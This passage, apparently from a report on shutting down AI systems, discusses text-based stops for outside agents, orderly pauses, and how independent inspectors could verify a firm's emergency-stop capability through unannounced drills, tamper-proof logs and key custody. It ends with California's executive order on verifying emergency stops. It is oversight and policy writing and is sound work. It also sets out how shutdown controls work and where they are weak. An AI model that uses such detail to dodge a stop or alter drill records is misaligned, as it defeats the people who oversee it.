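A text stop is therefore useful only in limited cases. A website owner may have no other way to try to stop a stranger's agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* suggests placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads, so that it disrupts fewer legitimate agents. An operator can also use a typed request to begin an orderly pause, as long as the pause has an enforced deadline.

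### Independent verification

A firm that runs its own drills also chooses the conditions, writes the pass marks and decides what to report. An outside inspector would need enough access to do the following:

- Compare the firm's list of running models with records it can't easily edit, such as a cloud host's bills or the power used by its chips.
- Confirm that the receiver is running the software the inspector examined, and find out who can change its keys, its triggers and its list of keyholders.
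- Choose the time of a drill without warning the staff, and hide leftovers of the inspector's own.
- Read the original logs of earlier drills, including failed ones, from storage that neither the agents nor the keyholders can alter.
- Watch the restart as well as the stop.

The firm's own officers can send the command while the inspector watches. The inspector shouldn't hold a key that can stop the live system, since a thief who robbed the inspector's office could then stop the systems of every inspected firm. The certificate should state which software version the inspector tested and lapse when the firm replaces it.

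Inspections of this kind have barely begun. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's safeguards and response, which a shutdown inspector would most need to see. California has gone furthest towards a permanent arrangement. In an executive order of September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on an emergency stop for the most capable models and said that independent bodies should continually verify that it works, according to Financial Express. Five days later his office named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Goldman has already asked who checks a company's claim that it can shut its model down. The order would give that job to independent bodies, but they will need access that companies have so far been free to refuse.
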